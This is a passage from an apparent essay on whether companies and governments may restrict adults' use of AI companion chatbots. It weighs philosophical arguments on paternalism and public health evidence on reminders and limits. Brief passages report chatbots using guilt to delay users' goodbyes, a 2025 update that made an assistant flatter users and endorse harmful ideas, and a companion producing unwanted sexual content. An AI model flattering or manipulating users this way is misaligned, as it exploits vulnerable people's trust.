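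This reply doesn't fully answer Arneson, since someone still has to decide how much pressure or confusion is too much. But it shows that once a company has corrected the mistake or removed the pressure, any further interference with a user who still wants to talk is hard paternalism, even if the company calls it soft.

### A fiduciary duty

Lawmakers could also leave people's choices alone and change what companies owe users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes holding conversational AI to a fiduciary duty, like the one that requires lawyers, doctors and investment advisers to act in their clients' best interests. He argues that a product designed to seem as attentive and competent as a human adviser should carry an adviser's responsibilities. The duty could fall on the companies, which would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect what users confide and put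 users' interests ahead of keeping them engaged. A company that used guilt to delay a user's goodbye would probably breach the duty, even without proof that the user was confused or addicted.

The phrase "best interests" is dangerous because the staff who designed the widower's cut-off could say they were serving his. Erickson takes this objection seriously and considers a user who asks for advice on the best vape. He thinks the assistant could warn the user and still give the information, and that it should refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. The line would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it affects other people.

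That leaves companies a lot of discretion, and the threat of lawsuits would push them towards caution. A family might sue over a death that the company failed to prevent, but few people would sue because an assistant had ended a pleasant conversation. Medicine and law suggest a firmer limit. A doctor may not normally treat a competent adult who refuses, and a lawyer must let a client accept a settlement even if the lawyer thinks it is foolish. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries also include parents and guardians, but they are the wrong model for a competent adult because they make decisions for the people in their care.

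A law could impose the duty of loyalty without letting companies decide what is good for their customers. The widower's assistant could then suggest that he ring his sister, but it would have to drop the subject if he said no. The company would also have to tell him if it made more money the longer he talked.

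## May an adult's free choice be overridden for their own good?

Suppose the company has done everything soft paternalism requires, and after two years the widower still wants his evenings with the assistant, knowing that it may change. To impose the thirty-minute cut-off for his own good, the company now needs a reason to override a free and informed choice.

### Self-knowledge and experiments in living

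One of Mill's arguments against such interference concerns knowledge. The widower cares more about how his life goes than anyone at the company does, and he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better. The company must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or right about most people but wrong about him. Researchers have studied few people his age, so any limit based on average results would be a guess in his case.

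Dworkin points out in his review of philosopher Sarah Conly's book *Against Autonomy* that Mill never wrote that people are the best judges of their own interests. Mill may have assumed that people are best at choosing the means to their own ends, but psychologists have since found plenty of evidence against that assumption.

Another argument for leaving adults free to choose is that other people can learn from the results. Mill wanted people to be free to try different "experiments of living" at their own risk, because the worth of a way of life shows only in practice. Close friendship with software is a very new experiment, and if companies had stopped it at the outset, nobody could have found out whether it suits widowers. The argument gives less support to the companies themselves, because they alter the experiment whenever they update a model and keep most of the results private.

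Mill also thought that people develop judgement only by using it. He admitted that someone could be guided along "some good path" without choosing it, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. A critic could object that the widower also gets little practice if he lets a chatbot do his thinking. But Mill would try to persuade him to change rather than cut off his access to the chatbot.

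### Sovereignty and insult

Feinberg's main argument applies to bad choices as well as good ones. A person who risks his life rashly is still risking his own life, and, in a passage that Arneson quotes, "it belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg compares this personal sovereignty to a nation's. Arneson replies that the comparison would also rule out the brief interference with ill-informed choices that Feinberg allows, because a nation's neighbours have no right to invade it even if it bases its policies on delusions.

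Feinberg meant his rule for the criminal law, so it is narrower than his language suggests. He accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. He could likewise have opposed criminal penalties over chatbots and still accepted a tax on companion apps.

Two later philosophers, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, think paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. Shiffrin argues in a 2000 paper that paternalists take over matters that are properly someone else's to control because they think their own judgement is better. Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), says that paternalists act on a low opinion of someone's ability to look after their own interests, and so fail to treat that person as an equal. On both accounts, paternalism does not require force. If the company made the assistant duller after half an hour because it thought the widower could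 not manage his own evenings, that would insult him as much as locking the screen would.

The cut-off slightly insults every adult it covers, because it treats them all as unable to decide when to stop talking. A defender might answer that it insults no one because it applies to everyone, as speed limits do. But speed limits mainly protect other people, whereas the cut-off overrides adults' choices for their own good.

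### What if the company could predict his wellbeing?

No company can yet show that it knows better than its users what will make them happy. But suppose a company trains a model on years of conversations, and independent tests show that the model predicts how content people will be in a year more accurately than they do themselves. The model predicts that the widower would be happier with the cut-off.

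The argument from self-knowledge would then lose most of its force, because the company would have a good prediction about this particular widower. The argument from experiments in living would lose less, because a model learns from lives that people have already led and has little evidence about how a new way of living will turn out. The need to exercise one's judgement would remain, and so would the widower's sovereignty, which never depended on his being right.

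Shiffrin's objection would also still hold, since she objects to substituting one person's judgement for another's even when the substitute is better. Quong's is easier to challenge, because the company's low opinion of the widower's judgement would now be correct. But acting on a correct opinion can still be insulting. A man who knows that his brother is hopeless with money would wrong him by taking away his wallet.

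The prediction also depends on what the company measures. If it trained the model on answers to a question about life satisfaction, the widower could reply that he cares more about having someone to talk to about his wife than about his score. If the prediction is good, the natural thing to do is tell him. If he understands it and carries on, the company can justify the cut-off only by claiming that its measure of his good should outweigh his own.

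### Conly's four conditions

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly argues that people are so bad at pursuing their own goals that governments should often stop them from acting on their decisions. She begins with Americans who eat too much, borrow too much and save too little. They have already heard the warnings, and she doubts that more willpower will help them. She wants the state to stop people from defeating the goals they have, not to choose their goals for them.

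Conly would allow a paternalistic law if it promotes people's own long-term goals, is likely to work, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is the most efficient way to get those benefits. A hypothetical ban on selling romantic AI to adults would affect people such as a divorced 45-year-old teacher who has had an AI boyfriend for two years and fully understands that it is software.

The ban might promote her goals if she wants to remarry but keeps cancelling dates to talk to the AI. It would not if she has had enough of marriage and likes what she has. Many of Conly's examples concern health, which nearly everyone wants. People want much more varied things from their love lives, and a ban would treat everyone alike.

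The ban would probably reduce use, because most people would not bother to run a companion on their own computer. But general-purpose assistants can play a lover too, so the government would have to police affection in ordinary conversations or leave a large gap in the ban. Reduced use would justify the ban only if it brought the teacher closer to what she wants, and none of the studies described earlier tested whether people who lose an AI partner find a human one.

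People who already have an AI partner would suffer most under a ban, as Replika's users did in 2023. The government could avoid much of that grief by banning only new relationships. The benefits are doubtful in either case, since the month-long British trial found that relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on emotional health. Governments have also barely tried milder measures, such as a rule against manipulative goodbyes or a time limit users can set for themselves, so it is hard to call a ban the most efficient option.

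On present evidence, the ban fails. Better evidence might change the verdict on its effectiveness, drawbacks and efficiency, but the ban would still fail the condition about goals if the relationship is itself one of the teacher's goals. Dworkin lists people who put something else above their health, including Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and a Supreme Court justice who kept working after warnings that it would shorten his life. The teacher may feel the same way about her AI boyfriend. If so, spending time with it is her goal, and limiting that time would not help her reach it more efficiently.

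Conly could reply that the teacher has other ends, such as keeping her friends, and underestimates how much the relationship harms those ends. That may be true, and somebody should tell her. But to impose a ban for this reason, lawmakers would have to decide how much love should count against friendship in her life. They would then be choosing her ends, which Conly says they should not do. They also cannot assume that anyone who ranks an AI partner so highly has made a mistake, because then no choice could count as evidence against that assumption.

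Conly's argument does hold when the teacher's choices threaten the relationship itself. If she were about to buy a lifetime subscription from a company close to bankruptcy, a compulsory cooling-off period would serve her own goal.

Conly would rather punish suppliers than users. Dworkin considers this an improvement, but the supplier still goes to jail for selling people something they want, because the state thinks the buyers decide badly. He believes punishment should be reserved for wrongs to others. Governments could still inform people, tax the activity or require a permit.

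### Arneson's defence of hard paternalism

Arneson goes further than Conly because he thinks a person's present aims may themselves be mistaken. He holds that some things are worth having whether or not a person wants them, and that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad can improve anyone's life". But he also counts autonomy as a large part of a good life, so he does not want governments to run people's lives. He rejects the claim that the right against paternalism is absolute. A seat-belt law restricts people very little compared with a theocracy that dictates nearly every serious decision. He regards refusing to interfere as fanaticism when the intrusion is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

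He also argues that a strict rule against paternalism is unfair. Some people choose well because of genes and an upbringing they did nothing to earn, while others choose badly through no fault of their own. The rule suits people who choose well, since they rarely need protection, but leaves those who choose badly to suffer the consequences.

William Edmundson's *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) argues that Arneson's proposal needs an "ideal-regarding" idea of interests, on which living up to an ideal can be in someone's interests even if they do not share it. Edmundson considers this a drawback but allows that it may be worth accepting. The drawback seems especially serious for AI companionship, because the company would need an ideal of friendship on which the widower's evenings are bad for him although he is content with them.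 People disagree about that far more than about whether a fractured skull is bad for a motorcyclist.

Arneson is right that the right to be left alone has limits. If one in a hundred informed users of a companion app died because of it, a government should ban the app even if the users objected. The widower's case is very different, because the cut-off restricts whom he may confide in, which is much more intrusive than a seat belt, and nobody knows whether it would help him. The argument from fairness does not clearly favour the cut-off either, since some people who choose badly may also be isolated and would lose the most from it.

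### Harm to other people

If the conversations harm someone else, Mill would ask whether the user has broken a definite duty to somebody. He would not punish anyone simply for being drunk, for example, but he would punish a policeman who was drunk on duty. A father who leaves his children unfed while he talks to an AI girlfriend has clearly broken such a duty. The authorities should act on the neglect, and they would have the same reason to act if he had been playing golf.

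Partners are a harder case. A wife who discovers her husband's AI romance may be as hurt as she would be by an affair with a person, and she may reproach him or leave him. But many countries do not treat adultery with a human being as a crime, and it would be odd for them to criminalize a romance with an AI.

A general limit on these grounds would need evidence that AI companionship causes neglect and that existing duties to children and partners cannot deal with it. Surveys of users will not settle whether it causes neglect, because people are poor judges of whether they are neglecting others. A better study would also question partners and children, start before the user took up the chatbot, and compare these families with others in which someone took up a different absorbing hobby.

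Millions of individually harmless choices could also add up to a harm. If enough people spend their evenings with AI, clubs may close and single people, including those who never use a chatbot, may find fewer others to meet. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) mentions concern about a decline in social communication across society, but only as background. The studies described earlier measured what happened to users, so they don't provide the evidence about non-users that this argument needs.

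Researchers could look for this effect on non-users by comparing towns or countries where AI companions spread at different times, and checking whether non-users saw less of other people afterwards. They would have to separate the effect from those of smartphones and working from home. They would also have to show that a limit on AI would bring people back together, and do it better than alternatives such as paying for more places to meet. So few American adults use chatbots for companionship that a large effect on everyone else is unlikely so far, though that could change as today's teenagers grow up.

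Even good evidence would leave a moral difficulty. Nobody has a right to the widower's company at the bowls club. Mill thought that society could bear such diffuse harms when a person breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable individual. A government that cut off his chats to keep the club going would be treating his free time as a public resource. The argument is much better support for spending public money on the club.

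### When a company refuses

A company that declines to offer romantic AI is only turning down business, while a legal ban would close every lawful source of it. Under Feinberg's account of sovereignty, the teacher has a right to be left alone but no right to other people's services, and freedom of contract protects the company as well as her. When OpenAI shelved its adult mode, adults were still free to look elsewhere.

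A refusal can still wrong someone in a smaller way. A baker who refuses to sell a cake to a fat customer for the customer's own good may be within his rights, but he has insulted the customer. By Shiffrin's test, whether the company has insulted the teacher depends on its reason for refusing. It has passed judgement on her if it refused because it thinks grown women cannot handle an AI boyfriend, but not if it refused because it thinks erotica would damage its reputation.

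A company has a legitimate interest in avoiding ruinous lawsuits, and restricting users out of fear of liability does not insult them either. But if courts or lawmakers make the company liable whenever an informed adult comes to harm, they indirectly restrict that adult. They should defend this restriction as they would defend a ban, rather than treat it as a private business decision.

The usual advice to disappointed customers, to shop elsewhere, is reasonable for people who have not yet started using an AI companion but less so for those who already have one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts on the Chinese platform RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies, from the four months after China published its rules on human-like AI. Several large companies restricted or withdrew companions that users had created, while others continued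 operating with adjustments. Users who saved their chat records and moved to another service found that this did not necessarily restore the shared memories or the companion's familiar manner. Moving also left them dependent on another company's decisions. Rebuilding the companion on their own computer gave users more control, but not everyone had the equipment or skill to do it.

These users also argued about whom to blame. Some argued that their own company could have continued, since other services had survived, while others replied that those services had different functions or safeguards. Yuan and colleagues studied public posts on one platform, so they cannot say how common any of these views were, and they do not claim that the rules caused any particular withdrawal. But the dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a company's decision from a government's, because when a law is vague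 and a company is cautious, users can lose something that neither the government nor the company openly chose to ban.

Companies also escape most of the checks on governments. In a democracy, legislators have to pass a law in public, voters can remove them, and a court may strike the law down. OpenAI can change how it treats hundreds of millions of people without asking any of them. So a small app that never offered romance does an adult little or no wrong by refusing it, but a dominant company that suddenly withdraws a companion for paternalistic reasons it does not admit may do nearly as much wrong as a legal ban.

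### The power to rewrite a relationship

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks the problem begins before a company withdraws anything. The company is a third party to what looks like a relationship between only the widower and the assistant. It decides how the assistant responds, can alter the assistant without its consent or resistance, and can end it. A boss or a therapist may influence a human friend, but neither could give her a new personality overnight.

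Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". The company uses it from outside the relationship, where the user cannot hold the company to account. The widower could ask a friend who turned cold why she had changed, and she could apologise, but if the assistant turns cold, he can ask only the assistant, which did not make the change.

Lange objects to combining this power with a product that invites people to trust and confide in it as they would in a friend. He does not object to the power alone, because novelists have similar power over their characters. His example is a financial firm whose advisers follow a script for winning clients' trust. After months of giving clients personal attention, the firm cannot excuse itself by saying it never promised anything. Even if it gives fair notice and pays compensation, it has encouraged clients to expect a personal loyalty that it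 has kept the power to end. Lange calls this wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the product but other considerations may outweigh it.

An obvious objection is that users know they are talking to a company's software. Lange replies that the product creates the expectation anyway, by remembering what people confide and asking about it later. This reply is convincing when a companion tells users that it will always be there, but less so for the widower, who expects the assistant to change one day and wants it in the meantime. Saying that the company has still misled him means setting aside his own account of what he expects, which is uncomfortably close to paternalism.

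Lange wants companies either to stand behind statements such as "I'll always be here for you" or to stop their products from making them. He also suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, and advance notice of personality changes, with an opt-out period. If a service closes, users should get help with the transition and be able to take their history with them.

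He applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose assistants. A company that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion must either design it to disengage or accept the duties that come with allowing such use. The first option might justify cutting the widower off if the company had applied it from his first evening. But the company has let him rely on the assistant for two years, so it should at least give him warning and time.

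The power to revise an assistant also protects people. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse harmful ideas, then reversed it within days. A company that had promised never to change the assistant's personality could not have reversed the update.

### What users would accept

Few researchers have asked people with AI companions which limits they consider legitimate. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults recruited through Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). Participants had used companions for between four months and five years. They generally wanted neither prohibition nor deregulation. One accepted intervention over suicide or paedophilia, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

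Participants cared about how a company intervened as well as when. A ChatGPT user noticed a change of tone and a blue badge when the safety system took over, and felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling". Another participant preferred the fixed disclaimers on Google's Gemini, which did not change the conversation. One person distrusted OpenAI's motives, believing it was using concern for users as a cover for cutting costs, and called this "benevolent paternalism". The interviews cannot show whether that was true, but users are more likely to suspect a company's motives when it hides its reasons.

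Some participants wanted more protection from the companies. One had used an AI companion to work through emotions, until it began producing sexual fetish content that the user had not asked for and could not stop. According to this participant, the lead developer blamed users who reported such problems, and critical posts disappeared from the forum. A rule requiring companies to fix such faults would give adults more control over their relationships with companions.

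Participants were sometimes frank about the risks. One said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." A hard paternalist might take this as proof that information is not enough, while Mill might see an adult who has weighed the risk and accepted it. The interviews do not establish which reading is right, because someone who knows about a risk may still be unable to stop.

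Eom and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards committed users and leaves out people who quit after serious harm, who might want much stricter rules. With only 20 volunteers, mostly English-speaking and Western, they cannot say how common these views are. But the interviews suggest that a company could step in when someone is suicidal without losing the goodwill of many committed users, as long as it did not otherwise interfere with their companions.

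## What does public health ethics require of a restriction?

A seat-belt law burdens every driver on every trip so that a small number of people survive a crash. A company or government that limits AI companionship also sets one rule for millions of adults, most of whom would be fine without it, often before anyone knows whether the rule works. Public health ethics is about when such measures are justified.

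Public health officials cannot ask everyone in a population for consent, as a doctor can ask each patient. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says in *Public health ethical issues* (2007) that a fair and open democratic decision can sometimes replace individual consent if the interference is small. OpenAI has no such procedure for its users. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, note that private groups often have more freedom than governments because they don't have to justify themselves to the public in the same way. These groups must still respect autonomy and privacy and disclose conflicts of interest.

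Whether the way a widower spends his evenings is a health matter depends on how health is defined. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, though the Nuffield Council points out that not everyone accepts this definition. Under it, having too few friends could count as poor health even in someone who is content. Suicide and psychosis are health matters under any definition, and the case for public health measures is strongest there.

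### Five conditions

Childress and colleagues propose five conditions for a measure that promotes public health at the expense of another value, such as liberty, privacy or justice:

- Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect people's health.
- Proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh its costs, including any loss of liberty or privacy.
- Necessity: no less troubling measure would achieve the same goal.
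- Least infringement: the measure interferes no more than the goal requires.
- Public justification: those responsible explain the measure to the people it affects, and give reasons that those people could in principle accept.

Necessity and least infringement overlap. Childress and colleagues use the example of tuberculosis patients who may not finish their treatment. If rewards for finishing it would work, officials should offer those rather than detain patients. If they have to detain someone, least infringement requires them to keep the detention as short as possible. Anyone who proposes the harsher measure has to give supportable reasons for believing it is necessary, but they don't always have to try the gentler one first.

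The widower's thirty-minute cut-off does badly on these conditions. Nobody has shown that it would improve his health, and the company could let him set his own limit instead. The company could meet the condition of public justification by announcing the rule and its reasons, but it would fail that condition too if it quietly made the assistant duller instead.

The conditions favour selective measures over universal ones, and voluntary measures over compulsory ones, where these would achieve the goal. Childress and colleagues reject even voluntary HIV screening of the whole population, but consider compulsory screening of donated blood easy to justify. Selective measures are harder to design for chatbots, because a company has to read or scan conversations to find the users in trouble. This means monitoring more people in order to restrict fewer, and the company will still flag some who are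 in no danger.

Childress and colleagues doubt that any formula could settle how much privacy to give up for how much liberty. So two people can accept all five conditions and still disagree about whether a company should scan conversations for signs of a crisis.

### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council ranks public health measures on an intervention ladder, where higher steps are more intrusive and need stronger justification. The table lists all eight steps from lowest to highest, with the Council's examples and a possible AI measure for each.

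| Step | Public health example | AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or monitor | Tracking disease with anonymous data | Publishing how many users show signs of emotional reliance |
| Provide information | A campaign to encourage walking | Telling new users that the company may change or retire the assistant |
| Enable choice | A programme to help people stop smoking | Offering a bedtime limit that users can set for themselves |
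| Change the default | Serving a healthier side dish unless the diner asks for chips | Switching off memory of personal conversations unless the user turns it on |
| Offer incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles for commuting | A discount for subscribers who keep to a limit they have set |
| Use disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes | A tax on companion subscriptions |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food | The thirty-minute cut-off, or a refusal to speak as someone's late wife |
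| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients | A ban on all emotional and relational use by adults |

The Nuffield Council says that doing nothing also needs a justification, because any policy implies a judgement about what is good for people. This matters for companion apps because people will use whatever design the seller finds most profitable if nobody intervenes.

The ladder ranks measures by how they affect people's options, so it is a poor guide to how much a measure will hurt. A food manufacturer can remove an ingredient without most customers noticing, although this is near the top of the ladder. A notice in the middle of a conversation about grief, telling a man that his only confidant is a machine, is near the bottom because it removes no option, but it can be intrusive and could upset him badly.

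The best-known criticism of the intervention ladder, made by Griffiths and West in *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), is that it assumes people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes. This is an extreme form of "negative liberty", or freedom from interference. Griffiths and West propose a two-sided ladder on which a measure can either increase or reduce autonomy.

The difference matters for manipulative goodbyes. The Nuffield Council places restrictions on an industry among the most intrusive measures. By that ranking, a law against chatbots that beg or tease users into staying would need an especially strong justification, even though it helps users leave when they have just said they want to. On a two-sided ladder, the law could count as a gain in users' autonomy, and so could a bedtime limit that the widower sets and can't lift until morning.

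A company could misuse this approach by claiming that its cut-off frees people from their chatbots. One safeguard would be to count a measure as a gain only if it gives users a new option, removes pressure on them or helps them stick to a decision they have made. The cut-off does none of these things for the widower.

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, goes further and argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions and conflicts with the Nuffield Council's own values. The Council does say that its goals and constraints have no fixed order, whereas the ladder always starts from the measure that interferes least. The Council also wants policies to reduce health inequalities, which the ladder does not measure. The ladder is still useful as a checklist, because anyone who proposes a ban has to explain why seven milder kinds of measure would not be enough.

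### The prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave one of the best arguments for burdening people at low risk. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he pointed out that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. A measure for everyone can then prevent many cases while doing very little for each person who takes part. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

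Whether the public health case for restricting everyone applies to chatbots depends on how the risk is spread among users. Suppose a million adults use a companion app and 10,000 of them are highly vulnerable. If 5% of the vulnerable group come to serious harm, that is 500 cases. If 0.1% of the other 990,000 do too, that adds 990 cases, and a company that protected only the vulnerable group would miss two-thirds of the total. But if the risk to everyone else is one in 100,000, a strict rule for everyone would burden those 990,000 people to prevent only about ten cases among them.

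The most serious harms probably fit the second pattern, since most of the risk seems to fall on people already in crisis. This favours measures that respond to signs of a crisis over a limit on everyone's evening use.

Loneliness could fit the first pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a four-week experiment which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. It included more than 12,000 French adults, far more than the month-long British and MIT trials. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose assistant can shift people's preferences towards AI for emotional support, even without prompting. A changed preference is not in itself a harm. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependency-like use and the loss of human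 contact as documented in some groups but not yet measured as population-wide effects.

Even if the harm were widespread, the paradox would not support the widower's cut-off. A thirty-minute limit affects only heavy users, but on Rose's argument most cases would occur among the many light users. That argument suggests a small change for everyone instead. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes one such change that would take very little from individual users, stopping companies from using time spent, message counts and return visits to shape emotional conversations.

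### Do reminders and break prompts work?

New York and China already require companies to send adults repeated notices or reminders. These measures are low on the ladder, so they need less evidence than a ban does, but they must still meet the effectiveness condition.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not change how much it influences them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to change their opinion of a policy. A notice that it was an AI did not change how much it persuaded them. A notice that also disclosed that it would try to persuade them, and how, reduced persuasion slightly (d = 0.25). The experiment did not measure attachment, but it suggests that the widower might learn more from a notice that the company earns money from long conversations, if it does, than from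 a reminder that his friend is an AI.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in everyday use. They gave a browser extension to 45 American adults who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension used a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and claims to have human feelings. It recorded the problems silently for the first week and showed them to the user during the second.

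Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour hardly changed. They challenged a flagged reply, checked it or asked for sources 8.7% of the time in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .321). They rated only 42% of the warnings about human-like language as helpful, compared with 80% of those about overconfidence. One participant felt more comfortable trusting replies that had no warning, which could be risky if the tool missed a problem.

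The study had no control group, and participants rarely talked about their feelings. Elangovan and colleagues classified only one conversation in the two weeks as being about mental health. Their results are therefore better evidence about fact-checking than about companionship. They do show that people can like and remember a warning without changing their behavior much.

Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot might even make attachment worse. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know this. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could also sadden someone who has no other source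 of support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases it could encourage a wish to die to join the chatbot, and cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

The evidence is mixed on whether people confide more in AI they see as human. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) surveyed 2,400 people and compared groups by how they saw AI. People who most strongly saw it as non-human and also found its reasoning similar to their own had 11 times a baseline group's odds of confiding in it. But the comparison combines two perceptions, and a single survey cannot show that either one causes people to confide. PsyPost reports the opposite result from an experiment with only 22 adults, who disclosed more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human.

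Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue plausibly that reminders can cause harm, but they haven't proved it. They don't oppose all reminders, and they want researchers to test the wording and timing, according to Michigan State University (2026). A notice at the start is easy to justify because it burdens users little and corrects a mistake that some people may make. Repeating the notice every three hours, as New York requires, is harder to justify for someone who already knows and may be upset.

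Prompts to take a break are meant to affect how long the user chats rather than what the user believes. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* (2025) describes a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break and makes the user select "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI said it measured success by return visits rather than session length, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). By that measure, the company's results don't suffer if the widower goes to bed early and comes back the next day.

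No published trial appears to have tested whether such prompts improve adults' wellbeing. YouTube had issued more than three billion break reminders by 2020, according to Fast Company Middle East, but that figure does not show how many viewers stopped watching or benefited.

A chatbot's own messages may also work against the prompt. *Generative Confidants* (2026) found that chatbots had repeatedly reminded 12 participants of their availability, with messages such as "I'm here whenever you need to talk". A company could reduce these messages without interrupting anyone. That might help more than a pop-up, but it needs testing too, because some people may find the messages comforting.

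### What gambling research shows

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 studies. Pop-ups had a moderate effect on gambling behaviour, about half a standard deviation (g = 0.51), and a slightly smaller effect on beliefs (g = 0.41). But many of the studies were short laboratory experiments, and people may behave differently when they gamble at home with their own money.

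The effect looks much smaller on a real gambling site. In *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (2015), Auer and Griffiths compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Players ended the session after 0.67% of the simple messages, and after 1.39% of those that added information about how other people gamble and about common false beliefs. The difference is only about one extra session ended for every 140 messages.

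If a break prompt did equally well with chatbot users, almost all of them would select "Keep chatting". The prompt would not necessarily have failed, because many users may have no reason to stop. A fairer test would be to ask people beforehand when they want to finish and then see whether the prompt helps them stop then.

Inviting people to set limits can also fail to reduce their losses. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, randomly assigned 4,328 online gamblers to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. They found no significant difference in the groups' losses over 90 days. The gamblers could choose any limit, including one too high to restrain them.

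Self-exclusion is a stricter measure, in which a gambler asks a casino or website to bar them for a fixed period and normally can't reverse the decision on a whim. Ladouceur, Sylvain and Gosselin (2007), in *Self-Exclusion Program*, followed 161 people who had excluded themselves from casinos in Quebec. Over up to two years, the participants reported weaker urges to gamble and more control. But they had all decided to seek help, probably at a low point, so some might have improved anyway.

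A small randomised trial was less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites*, Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2019) assigned 60 at-risk gamblers to either a week's self-exclusion or a comparison group. They found no effect on time or money spent gambling after two weeks, although some measures of desire and false belief had improved after two months. A week may be too short, and a trial with 60 people could miss a modest benefit.

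Few people use the strictest tools unless prompted. When Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury (2021) examined the accounts of nearly 40,000 Australian online gamblers, about 16% had used deposit limits and fewer than 1% had excluded themselves.

These results support offering chatbot users a limit they can set, since it places no burden on other users and may help those who want it. They don't give reason to expect much change in the average user. Self-exclusion would also be awkward to copy from gambling to chatbots. A gambler can stay off every betting site and still do their job, but someone who wants to give up an AI boyfriend may need the same assistant for work. The company would have to block romantic conversation for that user and leave everything else working.

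### Where the comparison fails

Comparing companion apps with gambling, alcohol and tobacco is reasonable in one respect, because sellers of all four can profit from customers who would rather cut down.

But a companion chatbot can provide the support that a lonely person needs. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), on people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, describes someone who started using a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy. Pubs and bingo halls offer company too, but a drinker can usually still go to the pub and order something without alcohol. Support and attachment are harder to separate in a chatbot, because the warmth that helps people may also be what makes them attached. In the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an ordinary assistant helped only slightly, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

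This affects fairness as well as effectiveness. The Nuffield Council wants public health policy to prioritize the most disadvantaged. A cut-off does little harm to someone with a therapist and a busy schedule, but much more to someone with neither.

It is also unknown how much use is harmful. British health officials advise adults not to regularly drink more than 14 units of alcohol a week, a figure based on decades of data about illness and death. Researchers have no comparable figure for conversation, so China's two hours and New York's three are guesses. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. If so, the widower's steady habit may be less worrying than that of someone who talks for ten minutes at a time but has gone from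 twice a week to twenty times a day.

Finally, a chatbot warning has to appear inside a private conversation. A cigarette packet carries the same warning for every smoker, and a casino can count a gambler's bets without knowing about his private life. But to judge whether a reminder would help or hurt the widower at a given moment, a company would have to analyse what he is confiding. An independent check can expose that information to another company. The *Safety Nudges* extension normally sent ChatGPT conversations to a model made by Anthropic, and Claude conversations to one made by OpenAI. Participants had agreed to this, but many people would not want a second company to read what they say about a dead spouse. A simple timer doesn't need to read the conversation, but it may interrupt him while he is describing his wife's death.

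## Would harm reduction serve adults better than withdrawal?

Harm reduction is a public health approach that makes a risky activity safer for people who continue it, without requiring them to stop. For the widower, it would mean changing how the assistant behaves during his evenings and letting him decide how many evenings to spend with it.

### Needles, methadone and vapes

In 1984 a drug users' union in Amsterdam, with help from the city's health service, began handing out clean syringes because hepatitis B was spreading among people who shared needles. HIV soon made the case for such exchanges much stronger. In Edinburgh, where the police had made syringes hard to get, doctors at one practice reported in 1986 that about half of the heroin users they had tested had HIV.

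In the mid-1960s, the New York doctors Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander started giving heroin users a daily dose of methadone, a long-acting opioid that prevents withdrawal symptoms. Their patients still depended on an opioid, but many could hold a job.

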